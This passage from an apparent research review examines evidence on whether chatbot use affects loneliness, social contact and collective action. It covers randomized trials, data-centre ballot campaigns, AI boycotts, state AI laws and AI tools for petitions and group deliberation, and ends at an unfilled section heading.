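Experiments on personal AI have so far measured loneliness and time with other people rather than union membership. They are relevant to collective action because people who see less of one another should get fewer invitations to join a group or help with a campaign. In 2024, the evidence suggested that chatting with an AI companion made people less lonely. By 2026, larger and longer experiments suggested that using AI left people slightly lonelier and with less company.

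### Short conversations with a companion

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, built a friendly chatbot called Jessie and tested it on people recruited online. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 in the Jessie group and from 38 to 31 among those who talked to a person. It hardly changed among those who used YouTube and rose from 41 to 46 among those who did nothing. About half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check and were excluded, which left only 54 people in the Jessie group, but the results held when the researchers included most of the people who had failed.

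They then had 314 people chat with Jessie for 15 minutes every day for a week, while 362 others only answered questions about their loneliness. Loneliness fell from about 37 points to 31 during an average chat, but there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day. Over the week, the Jessie group averaged 37 before its chats, while the comparison group averaged 37, 35 and 33 on the second, third and fifth days.

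How much loneliness fell depended on the chatbot's manner. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, it fell by nine points after a chat with Jessie but by only two after a chat with the same underlying model when it stuck to tasks and kept a formal tone. People felt that Jessie had listened to them. A kind reply on a Friday night could do the pharmacy technician some good. But De Freitas and colleagues measured only how people felt, so we can't tell from their experiments whether she would have phoned a friend instead.

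### Longer studies and a human alternative

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak to it, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. Their first analysis found small differences, such as slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal conversations. In the revised abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

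Fang and her colleagues compared kinds of chatbot conversation and had no group that went without a chatbot, so this result does not show that chatbots have no effect. Participants' average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the change of season could explain this.

They did find that people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and socialised less, whichever condition they were in. Average use ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer. Fang raised this question in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* and said that only further research could settle it.

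Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that when people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated. But that finding rests on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not clearly predict any loss of connection. Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory and urged caution. Heavy users are probably lonelier at least partly because lonely people turn to chatbots.

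Dunn also worked with Ruo-Ning Li on a trial that randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Some texted another student, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student. The drop was around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot users ended the trial as lonely as the students who wrote a sentence a day.

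Texting Sam did improve students' mood for a while, which fits the 2024 experiments. Sam's messages also contained more empathy than the students' messages. Li suggests that the students needed to give support as well as receive it, and says in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Brandtzaeg makes the similar point that users owe no favours in return for a chatbot's advice.

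A third of the students who had texted a person swapped contact details when the trial ended, so each of them gained an acquaintance who might later mention a meeting or a club. However, the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which gave the human partners an advantage over Sam. Also, few of the students were very lonely to start with.

AI may also help people feel part of an institution. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week trial in which students who used a companion came to feel less lonely and more connected to their university than students who received nothing. This sense of connection is closer to group membership than most of what these researchers measured, though a student can feel it without attending anything.

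### Daily personal conversations in France

For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran a much larger trial with French adults from an online survey panel. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to talk about their personal lives with an AI tool of their choice at least once a day for 28 days. The conversations could be as short as people liked and cover their day, their feelings or their worries. The other half carried on as usual.

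The three economists had published competing predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). The conversations might help people make sense of their problems or might make people dwell on them. They might also encourage people to see friends or might take the place of friends.

The results favoured the gloomier prediction in both cases. People asked to talk to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others. They ate dinner alone more often and, as Osmonbekov reports, spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant. If people can enjoy a chatbot that leaves them with less company, high user ratings are poor evidence that it does no social harm.

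Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the link between heavy use and loneliness, since the two groups should have been equally lonely at the start. The economists expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The trial can therefore produce clear statistical evidence of a change that few participants would notice.

Whether AI itself did the harm is less clear. The comparison group did not spend a few minutes a day discussing their worries with a person or writing about them in a diary, either of which might also have made people dwell on their problems. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. The instructions may also have led people to have conversations they would not otherwise have wanted. Someone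 who confides in a chatbot only when she needs to might fare better than someone who has to find a personal topic every evening.

Participants reported all the data themselves, including how often they had talked to AI. They knew what they had been asked to do, and some may have guessed that the study was about loneliness. That could have affected their answers about feelings, though it is less likely to have changed how many dinners they remembered eating alone.

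The trial gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot would calm the technician's anger at the supervisor. The chatbot may instead keep the insult on her mind while she sees fewer people who might do something about it. But the French participants reported feeling depressed, and depressed people are less likely than angry people to go to a meeting.

People who have little company may respond differently, because they give up little human contact by talking to a chatbot. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

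### Paying ChatGPT users to stop

The French trial tested personal conversations, but most people use AI mainly for practical help. Dora Zhao, Diyi Yang and colleagues studied this more typical use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for a time. 84% of them said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

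Studies that introduce people to AI measure its effects on new users in their first few weeks. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that AI assistants were already common when her team planned its study, so they wanted to measure the effects of sustained use. A deactivation experiment does this by taking AI away from habitual users. The method will also remain practical when few people are left who have never used a chatbot.

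Zhao and her colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They gave the second group one day rather than none to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to discourage people from dropping out. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. People who kept to the two-week break earned an $80 bonus.

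Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw other people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more supported. They did not clearly spend more time socialising on average, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. They worked about as many hours as before, and their mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

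An effect of 0.10 is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, stopping for two weeks would move a typical person from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than 46%. The rise in contact was somewhat larger, enough to move a typical person from having more contact than 50% of people to having more than 57%.

The estimate is also uncertain. The reported significance level implies that the true fall in loneliness could plausibly be between about 0.01 and 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers had planned a study large enough to detect an effect of 0.30, three times what they found. When a study is small relative to the effect being measured, statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces this problem. The team also departed from its planned method of analysis, but the planned method gave estimates of similar size.

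The participants' accounts only modestly support the idea that AI replaces requests for human help. After the two weeks, 42% of those who described their social lives said that little or nothing had changed, and another 42% said things had improved. Only 8% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI. Others said they had more free time and fewer distractions, but they might have gained the same from giving up a game or a television series. People may not notice every small question they ask a colleague, so 8% could be too low.

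Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes a day they had used it made no difference. This may be because people gradually build their routines around AI and ask others for less, though early users may also differ from later ones in other ways.

### Selection, self-reports and what stopping can measure

The researchers screened 7,900 people for the experiment, and 1,250 met all their conditions. Everyone who took part had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who earn their living with AI agents would probably have refused, and people who talk to an AI companion every night might have too. The results therefore apply best to regular American users who could manage without AI for two weeks. The effect on people who depend on it more could be larger or smaller.

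Participants reported their own loneliness and contact with others, and those assigned to the two-week break knew they were taking one. Some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The browser extension could confirm that participants had stayed off ChatGPT, but not that they had spent time with other people. In the one-day group, 74% of participants finished, compared with 86% in the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing answers if the people who dropped out differed in unmeasured ways.

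Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had stopped using AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. They said they were also using AI less, but account data from those who shared it showed no clear difference. The longer break may have had a lasting benefit, perhaps because they revived friendships or kept asking people for help, but they may also still have been giving the answers they thought were expected.

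Taking AI away does not exactly reverse the effect of introducing it. A programmer who has relied on a chatbot for two years may have forgotten how to do some tasks, and would then need more help from colleagues than she did before she started using it. In that case the experiment would overstate how much contact AI has displaced. But it would also understate the loss if she alone stopped, because her colleagues would still have their chatbots and no more reason than before to ask her questions. Researchers could measure changes in both the help people seek and the help they give by randomly choosing workplaces, instead of individuals, to stop using AI.

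The French and American experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. One added AI conversations and the other took AI away, and they covered different kinds of use. In both, the people with less AI were less lonely and saw other people more. Both trials rely on self-reports, but their other weaknesses are unlikely to have produced the same pattern by coincidence.

### A year with AI companions

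Neither experiment lasted longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, or used them more for company, spent less time with others in person. The associations ranged from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

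This is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments provide. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so someone may have turned to Character.AI because her friends had moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

The panel is more useful for showing how habits develop. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 173 described some form of companionship in the first survey and 217 in the second. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to rely on them more for company later. If users of general assistants change in the same way, a study of people who now want help with spreadsheets could miss effects that appear after they begin to confide in the assistant.

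### Contact as a substitute for measuring participation

None of these studies reports whether people joined an organisation, volunteered, voted or protested. The French *Questionnaire* covers lunches and dinners eaten alone, meetings with friends or relatives, and whether the respondent has someone to rely on, but not associations or politics.

| Study | Longest period covered | What it recorded about contact with people |
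|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One week | None |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Social engagement, including with family and friends |
| Li's student trial | Two weeks | Whether pairs swapped contact details |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Meals alone, meetings with friends or relatives |
| Zhao and her colleagues | Two weeks, plus a later survey | Number of people seen, time socialising, support |
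| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Time with people in person |

Less contact is a reasonable warning sign for collective action, but it matters whom people see. The technician would benefit from an extra dinner with her sister, but it wouldn't bring her closer to the colleague who has had trouble with the same supervisor. Zhao's team counted how many people participants saw, but did not report separate effects for relatives, colleagues and strangers. Contact and participation can also change separately. Faster broadband in Britain reduced involvement in political parties and some volunteering without clearly affecting how often people saw friends and family.

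Loneliness is an even less reliable guide to whether AI has made groups less attractive. Company is one of the selective incentives that groups offer, so a chatbot that cured loneliness would remove a reason to join. The short experiments of 2024 suggested that chatbots might do this. But if AI leaves people lonelier, as the French trial found, it has not met their need for company, and they still have a reason to join a choir or a union social club, although they may be too discouraged to go.

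A small fall in contact might also produce only a very small fall in membership. Suppose 1,000 people start work in a unionised company and 500 join the union, 200 of them because a colleague or representative asked, the same share of members as in the Norwegian survey. If AI reduced such invitations by 10%, and nobody who missed out joined anyway, 480 would join instead of 500. The loss could grow over time, since the 20 lost members would not recruit others. But researchers would need nearly 10,000 new employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the initial fall from 50% to 48%.

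Invitations would be easier to study than membership, because people receive them more often than they join anything. Researchers could ask participants whether, in the past two weeks, anyone had invited them to a meeting or asked them to sign or help with something. If 20% normally said yes, an experiment as large as the French one could detect a change of about 2.5 percentage points. An experiment the size of the American one, with around 250 people finishing in each group, could only detect a change of about 10 points or more.

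## Public attitudes and organised action on AI, 2024 to 2026

People in the United States have taken more collective action on AI as they have used it more. In November 2026, voters in dozens of towns sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. How much this counts against the claim that personal AI quickly weakens collective action depends on what people were organising against, and on how many more would have taken part if nobody had a chatbot.

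### How using AI changes political views

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested whether using AI changes what people want from government. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three tasks, which were improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Only 30% of participants normally used it every week.

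The people who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves or good overall, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses. They felt no more at risk of losing their jobs, but they were more in favour of the government providing retraining and placed themselves further to the left politically. Their support for government help with jobs and unemployment also rose, but less clearly.

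Haslberger and his colleagues suggest that users expected to gain from AI but worried about people who would not. They proposed this explanation after planning the study, and the results only partly fit it. Only men became more supportive of retraining, and women's support for unemployment benefits fell.

Still, the experiment doesn't suggest that help from AI makes people indifferent to others. Such help may shift their demands from limits on AI to compensation for the people it harms. AI companies would presumably prefer compensation, especially if taxpayers paid for it. The effect on support for limits also fits the theory of platform power, in which satisfied users side with a company against regulation. But half an hour with a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence of the effect of relying on one for years, and telling a pollster that the government should pay for retraining takes little effort.

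### Wanting a policy and signing a petition

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some first read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, while a control group read nothing. Everyone could then choose one of three Change.org petitions, one optimistic about the technology, one pessimistic and one balanced.

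In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. This gap probably exaggerates people's reluctance a little, because the survey company allowed a link to the petitions only on the final screen, when many people would have been ready to stop. Still, the huge majorities for protection from AI in the AFL-CIO's poll may likewise translate into much less action than the poll suggests.

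The politician's message changed what people wanted more easily than it changed what they were willing to do.

| Message about AI and automation | Share wanting politicians to intervene | Share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: higher productivity and new jobs | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced: an uncertain future with gains and losses | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
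| Pessimistic: fewer jobs and worse conditions | Up 6.7 points | No clear change |

Battiston and his colleagues summarise this by saying that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which somewhat overstates the result. The pessimistic message did not clearly reduce mobilisation, and the balanced one mainly put people off the optimistic petition, so it hardly weakened opposition to AI. The fall in willingness came mostly from people who had no settled view beforehand. A speech emphasising uncertainty may have given them a reason to wait. The changes in what people wanted had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of them again about two months later.

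A frightening message raised demand for action but did not make more people willing to sign, as Olson would have expected. This is the more useful result for the argument about personal AI. In the later survey, about half of respondents said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. Personal AI might replace these conversations.

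In 2024, parties in Europe and the United States rarely mentioned AI, and Battiston and his colleagues thought politicians were probably right to wait. Two years later, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI became an issue for voters after companies started building very large data centres near people's homes, not because of politicians' speeches about productivity.

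### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. They sided against the industry on 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

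Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the data center ballot measures started as citizens' initiatives and the rest came from elected officials. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer movement with members from both parties, backed charter changes in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, some with more than 70% of the vote. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) describes some of these votes as responses to a particular project and others as precautions by people who had watched what happened to nearby towns.

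Opposition to data centres built on older organisations. Mahoney traces much of the resistance to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution fought pollution from a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. In northern Florida, an organiser for Black Voters Matter, a voting rights group, found when knocking on doors that people almost always raised utility bills and data centres. A successful campaign in one place also gave other places a model to copy. When Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, voted in June on a permanent ban on data centres, the campaign's organisers hoped other cities would do the same (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

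Local campaigns had the advantage of needing few people. A charter amendment in a small Ohio city usually takes hundreds of signatures, which a handful of determined neighbours can collect in a few weekends. Conserve Ohio also tried to put a statewide ban on data centres on the November ballot, but it failed to get the 413,000 valid signatures required (*The Vindicator*, "Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures", 2026). At ten valid signatures an hour, collecting that many would take 1,000 volunteers about 41 hours each. Campaigns over the same grievance, in the same state and year, therefore succeeded when a small core of people was enough but failed when they needed an organisation of thousands.

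Politicians were responding to opposition to data centres well before the November election. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned them by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, but he lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed a pause on construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Maine's incoming governor has also called for a pause.

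### Bills, water and distrust of AI

Most opponents of data centres object to their resource use and pollution. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. The following month, Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and about a fifth mentioned economic harm, such as higher bills.

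Opponents cited AI itself less often. According to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*, 14% of opponents in the Gallup survey gave a dislike or distrust of AI as a reason, and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers, so at most about a quarter gave either reason.

Changes over time suggest the same thing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in June and July (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). These figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Annenberg offered a neutral answer. Over the same months, views of AI's effect on the country did not clearly change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Route Fifty's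 *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that the belief that data centres raise electricity bills and deplete the water supply spread considerably between January and July.

So the ballot measures are better evidence that Americans can still organise against an unwelcome building than that they can organise to govern AI. Blocking data centres can also constrain AI, because models need computing power. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. But banning a data centre gives a town no say in how companies test a model or how an employer uses it. The company may also build elsewhere, and Route Fifty lists Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia among the countries most in favour of new data centres.

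The Annenberg survey also found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, party, education and other differences. But 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre, almost the same as the 64% of non-users. Opposition was highest among people under 30, at 70%. Liking an AI assistant apparently does not make people welcome a local data centre, though heavy users might reconsider if they saw that bans made chatbots slower or more expensive.

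### Industry money

AI companies and their investors had strong reasons to fight back, and only a few of them had to agree to do so. They worked mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules on AI or moratoriums on data centres, and had spent tens of millions of dollars by October, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. An affiliate spent heavily in Ohio. Ruddock concludes that the network's spending achieved little.

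Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife had promised $50 million between them. After an intense backlash against the pledge, Brockman reportedly decided not to give the rest.

Organised money may still beat unorganised people. Olson's small groups do best when the public isn't paying attention, but the public in these towns was paying attention in 2026. A company that loses a vote on a data centre can still lobby to change the definitions in a safety bill, which few voters will read. The defeat of a candidate whom the industry supported is also weak evidence of voters' views on AI because, as Ruddock points out, grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement helped decide the election.

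### Boycotts, protests and campaigns to save a model

The largest consumer protest of the period began in late February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified military networks. Its rival Anthropic had just refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. A campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the app almost four times as often as usual, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026).

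The campaign's numbers are much harder to interpret. It first claimed 1.5 million participants, a figure that included people who had only shared a message or signed up on a website (Farrant, 2026). It later claimed more than 2.5 million, on an equally loose definition, when ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users (FOX 13 News, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost fewer than three users in every thousand.

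Many of those who did leave seem to have gone to another chatbot. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT within days as the most popular app in the United States. Having an alternative made the boycott easy to join, since the pharmacy technician could take her contract to Claude and lose very little. It also limited what the boycott could achieve, because customers who switch can punish one company for one decision, and may reward a stricter competitor, but they put no pressure on a practice that all the companies share.

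AI companies may also find it hard to tell a boycott from ordinary customer turnover. Only 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and the four largest providers lost between 55% and 80% of their subscribers within a year, according to card data described in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026). With so many customers leaving anyway, a boycott would have to be large, sudden and publicly explained for a company to know why they had left.

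Protests about the dangers of AI itself have stayed small compared with those against data centres. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the training of more powerful models, drew a few dozen people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. By the summer of 2026, people were rallying against data centres in dozens of American states. PauseAI's members are mostly worried about everyone's future, so each has little private reason to attend a protest.

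Some users have organised on behalf of an AI model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown attached to the older model's warmth complained on social media and started petitions, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the company did not reverse its decision. Their campaign is a small counterexample to the idea that companions isolate people completely, because private attachments to a chatbot led strangers to find one another and make a joint demand, although they wanted continued access to the product rather than limits on it.

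### Where state AI laws came from

Public mobilisation played a much smaller part in the laws that deal most directly with advanced AI. In California, Senator Scott Wiener wrote a safety bill, SB 1047, with the support of small advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the student-founded Encode. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. Two legislators, one a former software worker, sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes.

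Unions have won AI laws too, mostly on matters closer to their members' pay. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored a 2024 California law that restricts contracts letting studios use a digital copy of a performer. In 2025, the state's labour federation sponsored a bill to stop employers relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it. The same autumn, he signed a law on companion chatbots, after legislators heard testimony from a few parents whose children had died by suicide and found these parents very hard to ignore.

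This is some evidence against the claim that governing AI depends on mass membership. A few experts, a committed legislator and some small organisations won rules on the most powerful models, while a federation with more than two million members could not get its rule on automated dismissal. One explanation is that publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a developer, whereas the federation's bill would have constrained employers throughout the state. Small groups may be able to win rules the industry can tolerate, but need a larger force behind them to win more burdensome ones. SB 1047 fits this explanation, because it would have required more of developers and failed even though SAG-AFTRA supported it.

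Public opinion probably helped the small groups even though nobody organised it. A governor who knows that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI takes less risk in signing a bill. However, such opinion gives legislators little guidance about which bill to pass, and few voters would notice if an amendment removed the bill's most important provision.

### Rising protest without a comparison

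These events count heavily against a strong version of the argument, that people with capable assistants will stop organising. Americans adopted personal AI faster than almost any earlier technology, and in the same period they collected signatures, recalled a mayor and made data centres an election issue. Young adults, who use chatbots most, were the most opposed to a data centre nearby.

Rising attendance at public meetings doesn't rule out that personal AI reduced participation, because nobody observed the same towns without chatbots. For example, without personal AI, a proposed data centre might have raised attendance from 2% of a town's adults to 10%. If personal AI kept a fifth of those people at home, attendance would still have quadrupled, to 8%. Chatbots may instead have increased participation by helping residents read zoning rules and draft petitions.

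Data centres are also about the easiest AI issue to organise around. The site is visible, the neighbours already live near one another, and the council meets on a known date. No AI assistant can spare a single household the noise or the higher electricity rates. Voting in a secret ballot also requires very little of each supporter. Few of these conditions hold for a clerk whose employer has begun to score her keystrokes.

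Conserve Ohio plans to try again for a statewide amendment in 2027. Record turnout in November raised the number of signatures it needs, Kasler (2026) reports in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, because Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast for governor. The campaign was short of volunteers in 2026. It will now have to find even more, and keep them working for months after the excitement of the election has passed.

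## AI designed to support groups, 2024 to 2026

A better-written petition would do little for Conserve Ohio if it still had too few people to carry it door to door. But AI can do other campaign work, and several researchers argue that it could strengthen groups if developers designed it for them, though most of their ideas are still proposals. Researchers have mainly tested AI at writing and at finding agreement. It did both well, but the one large study that looked for a rise in participation found none.

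### The work of organising

People who share a problem first have to find one another. Software can search thousands of complaints and group those that describe the same problem in different words, such as "my shifts keep changing" and "the rota app never lets me plan childcare". This works only if the complaints are collected in one place, but the pharmacy technician's complaint stays in her private conversation with a chatbot.

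AI can draft a group's leaflets, letters and minutes in seconds, but translation may matter more. A warehouse whose workers speak six languages has 15 language pairs, and a bilingual volunteer covers one of them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI could make large public discussions affordable because each extra participant mostly requires more computing. The price of computing for AI tasks of a given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year, while human interpreters and facilitators have not become cheaper in the same way.

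Members also have to agree on what they want and negotiate for it. AI can summarise their positions, suggest compromises and show how opinion is divided. Seeing what others think may also make people more willing to act. Enríquez and colleagues cite a study in which showing people accurate pictures of public opinion made supporters of rival parties agree more with each other and increased their willingness to take collective action. This fits Pezold's finding that workers' decisions about unionising depend heavily on what their coworkers think.

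### Better petitions without more support

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had it eleven weeks before Australians did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this gap to compare how petitions changed with and without the tool.

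By one estimate, the tool wrote more than half of new petitions in the three countries. The median petition grew from about 110 words to about 164, and its vocabulary became more varied. Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool roughly 0.9 standard deviations higher on writing quality and persuasiveness. Petitions also became more similar to one another.

None of this brought them more support. Most petitions on the site fail early, and only 39% in the study's main period reached ten signatures. The tool did not raise that share. The share that received a comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The tool may therefore have helped slightly, but a large benefit is very unlikely. The number of people writing petitions stayed within the range expected from earlier trends,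 which suggests difficulty with writing had not been keeping many people away.

People who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards were less likely to get a comment on the second. However, people who wrote both without the tool also seem to have done worse the second time, and the two declines are too similar to attribute the first group's decline to AI.

Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the lack of extra support. The drafts may read well but lack local detail, readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, or people may feel less attached to a petition they hardly wrote and share it less. The third would matter most for collective action, because online petitions depend heavily on people promoting them elsewhere. The researchers could not observe this sharing, so that explanation is still a guess.

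A simpler possibility is that readers have limited time, so when every petition improves at once, none stands out. Good writing used to predict which petitions would win support, but it became a weaker predictor, or even a negative one, after the tool arrived. Good writing may once have shown that the author was willing to work for the cause, much as Tufekci thinks a large march used to show a movement's capacity. If so, models that write even better would not solve the problem.

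### The Habermas Machine

Writing a statement that people with different views will accept is harder than writing a petition. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do this, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

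Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a paragraph of opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predictions as ranked votes and showed the group the top drafts. The members then ranked these themselves and criticised the winner in writing, and the system used their criticisms to produce new drafts for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

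The researchers compared the system with people by having one randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups write a rival statement, with a bonus if the others preferred it. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better.

The discussions also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind. In that case, the main advantage of an AI mediator is that a group can use it whenever it wants.

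The system took account of minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minority opinions made up 29% of all opinions on average, and they had the same weight in the system's first statements. After group members criticised those statements, the minority's weight rose to 36%. Groups still moved toward the majority's view more often than toward the minority's.

In a final test, 200 people representative of the British population took part in three weekly sessions. Unlike participants in most citizens' assemblies, they did not hear from experts. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

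These experiments measured what people agreed with, but not what they would do about it. A union branch could use the system to settle on a pay demand, but it would still need to know how many members would strike for it.

### Larger groups and real disagreements

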